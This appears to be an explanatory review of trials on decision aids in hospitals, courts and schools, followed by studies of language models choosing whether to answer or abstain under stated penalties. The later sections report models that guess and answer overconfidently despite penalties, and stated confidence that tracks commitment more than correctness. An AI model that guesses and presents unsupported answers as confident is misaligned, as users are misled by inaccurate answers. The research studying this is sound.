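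Studies of other types of scan have also found modest effects or none. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. In a 2023 experiment, *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75.4% of 240 readings without AI and 78.3% with it. The difference could have been due to chance, but less experienced radiologists improved the most.

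Evidence from daily practice suggests that radiologists' use of an AI changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. The gain was therefore in how much work radiologists could do, which an experiment measuring accuracy on a fixed set of cases would miss. The drop in rejections isn't evidence of better judgment, though, since radiologists could be learning when to trust the AI or just deferring to it more often.

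## Trials and natural experiments in hospitals, courts and schools

The 227 radiologists' answers did not affect anyone's care. When a hospital, court or school gives forecasts to its own staff, researchers can see whether decisions change and whether anyone is better off. The strongest evidence comes from trials in which cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a forecast. Other studies use natural experiments, such as a new law or a cut-off that separates very similar people.

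### Survival forecasts for seriously ill patients

The SUPPORT trial aimed to spare dying patients long, painful treatment they might not have wanted. Connors, Dawson and colleagues first observed 4,301 patients at five American teaching hospitals (*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 1995). Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death.

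The trial itself covered another 4,804 patients and randomly assigned their doctors, by specialty group, to an intervention or to usual care. Doctors in the intervention group received forecasts of each patient's chance of surviving to any given day over the next six months, of disability, and of the results of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse talked to patients, families and staff about the patient's outlook and wishes.

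None of the outcomes that the trial targeted improved. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Outcome | Ratio, intervention to usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when written) | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
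| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

Poor forecasts weren't the reason the SUPPORT trial failed to improve care. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports that the model's AUC on the trial's patients was 0.78, the same as the doctors' own estimates, and that the model was slightly better calibrated. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.82, so each contributed some information that the other lacked.

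But the doctors had little to learn from it on average. Zhong and Lynn, in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, examined 1,757 of the SUPPORT patients, all with advanced cancer. The model's average forecast, the doctors' average estimate and the actual survival rate were almost identical at two months and at six. (This is only mean calibration, so doctors could still have been wrong about many individuals.)

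Correcting a doctor's estimate changes the right decision only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. Zhong and Lynn mention that cancer patients became much more likely to prefer comfort care once they accepted that they had even a 10% chance of dying within six months. Almost half of the patients in SUPPORT died within six months. If a patient's threshold is near 10%, a doctor who learns that the risk is 50% instead of 40% has no reason to act differently.

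The threshold also depends on what the patient wants, and doctors often didn't know. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) reports that survival forecasts reached the medical team on time in 83% of cases, but that patients' own accounts of their preferences were unavailable in 56% of cases during the first week. Many of these patients were presumably too ill to give one. Interviews with relatives or other representatives supplied some of the missing information, but a doctor could still have a well-calibrated probability and no good way to decide how to act on it.

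Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, reviewed ten explanations critics had offered for the failure, including that the nurses were too polite and too easy to ignore, and judged each one inadequate. Several of these researchers had worked on the trial, so they weren't neutral about whether it had been badly run. Zhong and Lynn think habit and the organisation of hospitals mattered more than information. For example, where patients died was strongly related to the number of available hospital beds, and forecasting survival couldn't change that.

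### Surgeons and a risk calculator

It is unclear how much the forecasts in SUPPORT changed doctors' beliefs. Greg Sacks and colleagues measured the effect of risk estimates on surgeons' beliefs directly in *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016). They asked 779 surgeons about four hypothetical patients for whom the best treatment was uncertain, and showed a random half of them a calculator's estimates of the risk of operating.

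The surgeons used the calculator's estimates when judging risk. For a patient whose bowel had lost its blood supply, the calculator put the risk of death or serious complications at 25%. Surgeons who hadn't seen this figure estimated 65% on average, and those who had seen it estimated 44%. But across the four cases, both groups were equally likely to recommend surgery, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale.

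This makes sense if surgeons compare the risk of operating with the risk of not operating. A surgeon who thinks a patient will almost certainly die without surgery should operate whether the operation's risk is 65% or 44%. *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), which also used four vignettes, found that surgeons were more likely to operate when they saw more benefit in the operation or more danger in not operating. Differences in perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. The calculator provided only one of the quantities they needed. Because the patients were hypothetical, there are also no outcomes to show whether any decision should have changed.

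### Reminders for cancer doctors

A later hospital trial did change doctors' behavior, by telling them which patients to talk to and when. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) studied serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about a patient's outlook and priorities. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics run by the University of Pennsylvania. All clinics began with usual care, and every four weeks a randomly chosen quarter of the clinic groups started using the new system.

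Each Thursday, an algorithm estimated every patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians got a list of up to six of the highest-risk patients with appointments the following week, excluding anyone with a risk below 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless they had opted out. A weekly email also compared each clinician's number of conversations with their colleagues'.

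Among appointments with high-risk patients, the share followed by a documented conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. According to the paper, the list gave names and any earlier conversations but not the patients' probabilities. The system's designers had already interpreted the probabilities and chosen a threshold, so clinicians didn't have to. A 10% cut-off implies that a missed conversation is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, which is plausible for a talk that takes time but has few other drawbacks.

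Calibration hardly matters for most of the patients on the list because the cut-off is only 10%. Their median predicted risk was about 35%, so even if every forecast had been twice the true risk, the median patient's true risk would still have been well above the cut-off. *Trajectories of mortality risk* reports an AUC of 0.89 for the algorithm in a study of patients at the same health system, but the trial's results don't include a calibration check.

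We can't tell from the trial whether the forecasts caused the increase or any reminder would have worked, because no clinic got reminders about patients chosen in some simpler way. Conversations with patients whom the algorithm hadn't flagged also increased, from 0.8% of appointments to 2.8%. There were so many of these patients that they accounted for just over half of all conversations under the new system. Clinicians may have become more aware of mortality risk in general, as Manz and colleagues suggest, or the emails may have encouraged them to have more conversations with everyone.

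The effect lasted through 40 weeks of follow-up. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the share of high-risk appointments with a serious illness conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Adjusting for the clinic and the date gave an odds ratio of 2.6, equivalent to a rise from 3.4% to only about 8%, so the unadjusted fourfold increase may exaggerate the system's effect.

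The benefit to patients is less certain. The share of dying patients who had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, and the difference was statistically significant after adjustment. But the adjustment made the difference look much larger, moving the odds ratio from about 0.7 to 0.25, and the share fell only from 8.3% to 7.2% among patients the algorithm had flagged. Deaths in hospital, admissions to intensive care and use of hospices didn't change, a result similar to SUPPORT's.

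*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up trial that tested the effect of more prompting. The trial kept the text reminders for all 4,450 high-risk patients and randomly added two other prompts.

| Added to the reminders | Patients with a documented conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
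| Weekly comparison of clinicians with colleagues | 11.5% |
| Short questionnaire to prepare the patient | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Neither addition helped by itself, and the evidence that they helped together was borderline (p = 0.049). More than 80% of these patients still had no documented conversation. The average forecast was probably too high, since 17.4% of all the patients died, but at least half of the patients in every group had a predicted risk of 18% or more, and a quarter had one of 30% or more.

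### A bail score in two American courts

Judges in many American courts see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone who has just been arrested. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for the risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Because the judge never sees a probability, checking the scores for calibration in the ordinary sense requires first assigning a probability to each score.

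Randomised trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties tested whether seeing the PSA changed judges' decisions. In Dane County, a clerk gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses 1,891 cases from the first year of that trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in Utah. The table shows the share of defendants on whom judges imposed cash bail, calculated from the published case counts and shares.

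| Place | PSA's recommendation | Cash bail, judge without PSA | Cash bail, judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Release without cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah | Release without cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah | Anything stricter | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, judges moved towards the recommendation in both directions, and the changes cancelled out, so they imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not they had the PSA. In Utah, nearly all the movement was towards release. The recommendation was to release about two thirds of defendants without cash bail, but judges did so for only 18% without the PSA and 24% with it.

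Part of the difference may be that the Utah judges had less information of their own. They decided from a file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they looked up. In Dane County, judges held a hearing, where a lawyer could tell them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. But Utah's judges were also much stricter than the PSA to begin with, so their decisions could change more.

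### Whether the bail decisions were better

Wrong bail decisions are hard to count because nobody knows whether a defendant who had to post bail would have committed a crime if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, address this by using the randomisation, which makes the share of defendants who would offend if released about the same with and without the PSA. So if judges with the PSA release fewer people who then offend, they must be imposing bail on correspondingly more people who would have offended if released. Likewise, if they release more people who don't offend, they must be imposing needless bail on correspondingly fewer.

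In the first year's data from Dane County, defendants released on a written promise to return who then committed a new crime made up 22.4% of all cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it. Defendants released the same way who committed no new crime made up 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

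They also estimated that if the judge had always followed the PSA, there would have been more needless bail and more errors overall in predicting violent crime. This doesn't show that judges could tell who was dangerous. The PSA recommended bail more often than judges imposed it, and because only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, any policy that imposes bail more often will make more errors when both kinds of error count equally.

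For violent crime, judges alone did better whenever needless bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. At that ratio, bail is justified only when a defendant's risk exceeds 26%, which is far above the average. Someone who thinks a violent crime is many times worse than needless bail could still prefer the PSA, and the data don't settle whether they would be right.

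In Utah, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. When judges didn't see the PSA, about 13% of the defendants it would have recommended for release were arrested or cited for a new crime within two years, compared with 22% of the others. (These figures include people who were in jail for part of that time, so they don't measure defendants' risk if released.) More people avoided cash bail when judges saw the PSA. Combining the published rates gives an overall rate of new arrests or citations of about 17% with the PSA and 16% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

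Imai and colleagues conclude that whether the PSA improved decisions depends on how much harm cash bail does. The more harm it does, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. They also object that a risk score doesn't show whether bail would prevent a crime, which is the problem with targeting by risk instead of benefit.

The results may not apply to other judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the effect measured in a trial changes with how strongly the judge responds to the score. If the judge mostly ignores the score, the trial provides little evidence of the effect the score could have with other judges.

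### Rules, discretion and conflicting aims

A government can attach a default decision to a risk score. Kentucky did this in 2011, when it made release without money bail the standard for defendants at low or moderate risk but let judges depart from it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also changed their practice more. Even a score that was perfectly calibrated for both groups could widen the gap between them in this way, because the gap comes from how judges apply the default.

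Mecklenburg County in North Carolina combined the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with training and new policies in 2014. Courts then used less money bail and released more people, with no rise in missed court dates or new crime, according to *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, Arnold Ventures' summary of research on more than 60,000 people. Arnold Ventures funded the PSA's development. The underlying research, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), describes the effects as those of policy changes related to the PSA, so the result can't be credited to the forecasts alone.

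Judges may also have good reasons to depart from a score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

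Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible. The best-response theorem doesn't cover a judge who also cares about blame, and such a judge can be right, by their own standards, to depart from the score. Leniency toward young people still removes much of the reduction in crime that the score might have brought, because age is one of the score's most useful inputs.

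### Dropout warnings and child protection

Wisconsin's public schools have used a system that forecasts which students are at risk of not graduating on time. Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues examined almost a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system ranked students accurately by risk. To test whether it helped them graduate on time, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories. Being labelled higher risk may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

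One possible reason is that schools didn't have enough effective help to offer. Perdomo and colleagues give another, which would apply even if they did. Suppose 40% of students at one school and 5% at another won't graduate, and risk varies little within each school. Individual forecasts would have a high AUC across the two schools, but a state could reach nearly the same students by sending its help to the first school. In Wisconsin, they argue, targeting by school and district could work about as well as targeting by individual forecast. The forecasts were accurate largely because they reflected differences between places that officials could already see.

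A trial in child protection had a better result. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether teams could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?* (2025), they report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for children's injuries by around 30%. The teams had an obvious action to take, opening an investigation, and they already met to discuss each report.

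The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score let them spend more of the discussion on other details of the report. If so, the score helped by changing how the teams used their own information, and a test of how closely they followed the score would have missed this benefit. Serious injuries are uncommon, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and a replication would be useful.

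### Comparing the trials

Better calibration doesn't line up with larger changes in behaviour.

| Setting | Evidence about the forecasts | Connection to an action | Change in staff decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | AUC of 0.78, slightly better calibrated than doctors | Nurse who encouraged discussion | None detected |
| Pennsylvania cancer clinics | AUC of 0.89, calibration not tested in the trials | Reminder on the day of the appointment | Large increase in conversations |
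| Dane County courts | Scores from 1 to 6 | Recommendation | Small, in both directions |
| Utah courts | Scores from 1 to 6 | Recommendation | Moderate, towards release |

Of the four trials, SUPPORT has the best evidence that its forecasts were calibrated, and it found no effect. The cancer clinics had the largest effect, though their forecasts may have been too high. These trials can't isolate the effect of calibration, because they took place in different decades and institutions and none randomly compared calibrated forecasts with miscalibrated ones.

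The prompts alone probably don't explain the different results, because SUPPORT also had a prompt of sorts, a nurse who spoke to patients, families and doctors. The two hospital trials also aimed to change different things. An oncologist who gets a text message can have a conversation that morning. Shortening a patient's time in intensive care may require agreement from the patient, the family and other doctors, as well as somewhere else for the patient to go. When the cancer trials measured outcomes such as time in intensive care, they mostly found no change either.

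Recommendations may also change decisions more when staff start further from the recommended practice. Cancer clinicians were talking to very few high-risk patients, and Utah's judges were releasing far fewer people than the PSA recommended. In Dane County, judges already made the recommended decision in 70% of cases before seeing the recommendations, and seeing them raised this only to 76%.

A trial could separate these explanations by giving some staff reminders without a forecast, some a forecast without reminders, and some both. Takvorian and colleagues used this kind of design to compare prompts, but every clinician in their trial already had reminders based on the algorithm. A hospital could add a group whose reminders were based on a simple rule, such as one using cancer stage, to measure how much the individual forecasts contribute.

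## Tests of AI systems acting on their own probabilities

In the hospitals and courts above, a person decided what to do with each forecast. A language model often decides for itself whether to answer a question, say that it doesn't know, or ask for more detail. The best choice depends on both its chance of being right and how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model can estimate that chance well and still choose badly.

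### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposed a scoring rule for testing this choice. The instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the same exchange rate that net benefit uses in medicine. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

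p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses 3.)

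A model that can ask for help should have a higher threshold for answering immediately. Suppose it loses half a point for asking the user a question, but the question always leads to the right answer. Asking is worth 0.5 points, so with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer immediately only if it is more than 87.5% sure. In the tests with stated penalties described below, models can only answer or abstain.

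### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which amounts to a confidence threshold of zero. Abstaining then never raises the score, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 40 questions and 20% sure of its answers to 60 others. If only right answers count, it scores 48 on average by answering everything and 36 by skipping the 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores −108 by answering everything and 24 by skipping the 60. The model's confidence is the same in each case, but a developer who chooses between models by the first score will pick one that guesses over one that abstains.

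Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about their paper, includes results for two models that show how much this scoring matters. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to the same answers.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
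|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Calibration can contribute to false answers. A language model first learns to predict text, and its probabilities at that stage tend to be well calibrated. For a birthday it has never seen, a calibrated model spreads its probability over all possible dates. If it then picks one at random, it will almost certainly be wrong. The probabilities are reasonable, but no date is likely enough to meet any ordinary confidence threshold for answering, so the best response is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove a related lower limit on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there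 only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Raising the stated penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer less often when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions in many subjects). They stated a penalty between 0.1 and 100 in the prompt and asked the models to give either an answer with a confidence level or "ABSTAIN". At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

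The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a mistake. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of making a mistake.

Every model's confidence was badly calibrated on HLE, with ECEs of about 47 to 85 percentage points. On GPQA, four models had ECEs of 10 points or less, so their results are a better test of whether a model acts on reasonably calibrated confidence. The table compares these models' own decisions with what they would have scored if a program had applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues divided each score by one plus the penalty, to make scores comparable across penalties, and then averaged over all penalties. A model that always abstains scores zero.

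| Model | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: threshold applied | HLE: ECE | HLE: own decisions | HLE: threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 51 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 57 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5 nano | 9 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 47 | −0.34 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 49 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

All four would have scored higher on GPQA by following their own stated confidence, so it contained useful information that they hadn't used. The threshold also greatly reduced the losses on HLE, but it couldn't correct the overconfidence. At penalties of 10 or more, all ten models would still have scored higher by abstaining on every HLE question.

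The basic prompt may have encouraged answering, because it asked for the model's "best answer". It also left the model to work out the threshold from the penalty. A second prompt told models to use their confidence and to abstain if they weren't sure enough, but their behaviour hardly changed.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues got a stronger response from models when they stated the threshold, t, explicitly. They used an equivalent rule in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. They gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions, and all four abstained more as t rose. The next table gives average scores with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

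| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the consistency check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. This improved every score in the table. But when the prompt didn't state the rule and only accuracy counted, the check lowered every model's score, including a drop of 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro.

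At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to apply the threshold, since a model with accurate confidence would score just as badly if it answered questions it was only 60% sure of.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations. The main tests used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

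| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The models abstained about as often at a threshold of 50% as at 90%, so the rise from 20% to 91% does not show that they had become appropriately cautious. Without the extra line, they abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, when they should have abstained more. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with acting on any fixed estimate of the chance of being right.

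Moon then showed each model its own answer along with the probability that it was correct, so the model had nothing to estimate, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the small models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which each have 14 billion parameters, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they abstained by only about 3 percentage points, even with the extra line.

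Other studies suggest that larger models respond somewhat more to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports tests of 11 frontier models on mathematics, medicine and science questions with penalties as high as 100, and Moon summarises their response as partial. Wording can also matter a great deal. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that, when the evidence was neutral, one model's abstention rate rose by 41 percentage points if the user insisted on a claim. Part of that rise may have occurred because the researchers' count of abstentions included replies in which the model said it couldn't confirm the claim.

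Confidence may still affect what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without the option to abstain, and argues that confidence helps determine which ones they skip. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So a model's confidence can affect which questions it skips even if the penalty has little effect on how many it skips. But if stated confidence mostly measures readiness to answer, it is a mistake to compare it directly with a threshold for the probability of being right.

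### Applying the threshold outside the model

One remedy is to let an ordinary program make the final decision. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new chat whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". Moon recalibrated these probabilities with isotonic regression, and the program released only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above the threshold. The scores below use OpenAI's penalties and are calculated from Moon's published averages.

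| Threshold | Answered by models with the "I abstain" line | Answered with the outside threshold | Points per 100 questions, models | Points per 100 questions, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The outside threshold did clearly better at 50%, mainly because it let through many more answers, 71% of which were right. The difference at 75% could have been due to chance.

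Calibration becomes essential once a program applies the threshold. In a separate test of OLMo 3 7B with a penalty of 3, the program lost 0.89 points per question using the model's uncorrected probabilities. Recalibrating them with 100 labelled questions reduced the loss to 0.04 points per question, and using 200 produced a gain of 0.02.

Recalibration doesn't always transfer to new questions, though. When Moon recalibrated the 12 small models on trivia questions and tested them on questions that included many obscure subjects, the outside threshold at 75% did worse than abstaining on everything. A company using this method would need labelled questions similar to the ones its users ask.

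### Training on explicit penalties

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions to answer only when its recalibrated probability was above a stated threshold, either 50% or 90%. Afterwards, it answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen in training. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

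Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it scored above zero at two thresholds between the ones it had trained on. Asking for a short reply still undid the effect. This was a single training run with more examples than before, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

Training the model to state calibrated confidence failed in a different way. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. This was much closer to its real accuracy than its earlier near-certainty, but like the flat 15% forecast for patients, it was no help in telling good answers from bad ones. With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, the model would never answer.

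These failures may be specific to the method and the model. The same kind of threshold training helped Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question at a 75% threshold it had not been trained on. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and others in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high. A single model that had to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly. Training for one penalty could suit a medical chatbot whose mistakes are always serious, but not a general assistant whose mistakes vary in seriousness.

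### How often current models guess

Most of these experiments used models that are older or much smaller than today's best. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes newer models' guessing rates on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The guessing rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026 the company reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

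Such a large gap suggests that advanced models can avoid frequent guessing. Guessing can also affect a model's ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on the company's overall index to fewer hallucinations. This fits the argument that developers have more reason to reduce guessing if prominent tests penalise it.

These rates don't measure calibration. A model that has a 60% chance of being right on every question and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its guessing rate is still 100% if it answers everything and 0% if it always abstains. Answering everything is right if the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, and abstaining is right if it is 75%. A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, is MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion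 parameters. To find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses too much, a tester would need to record its confidence in each answer and check whether it abstains more when the stated penalty rises.
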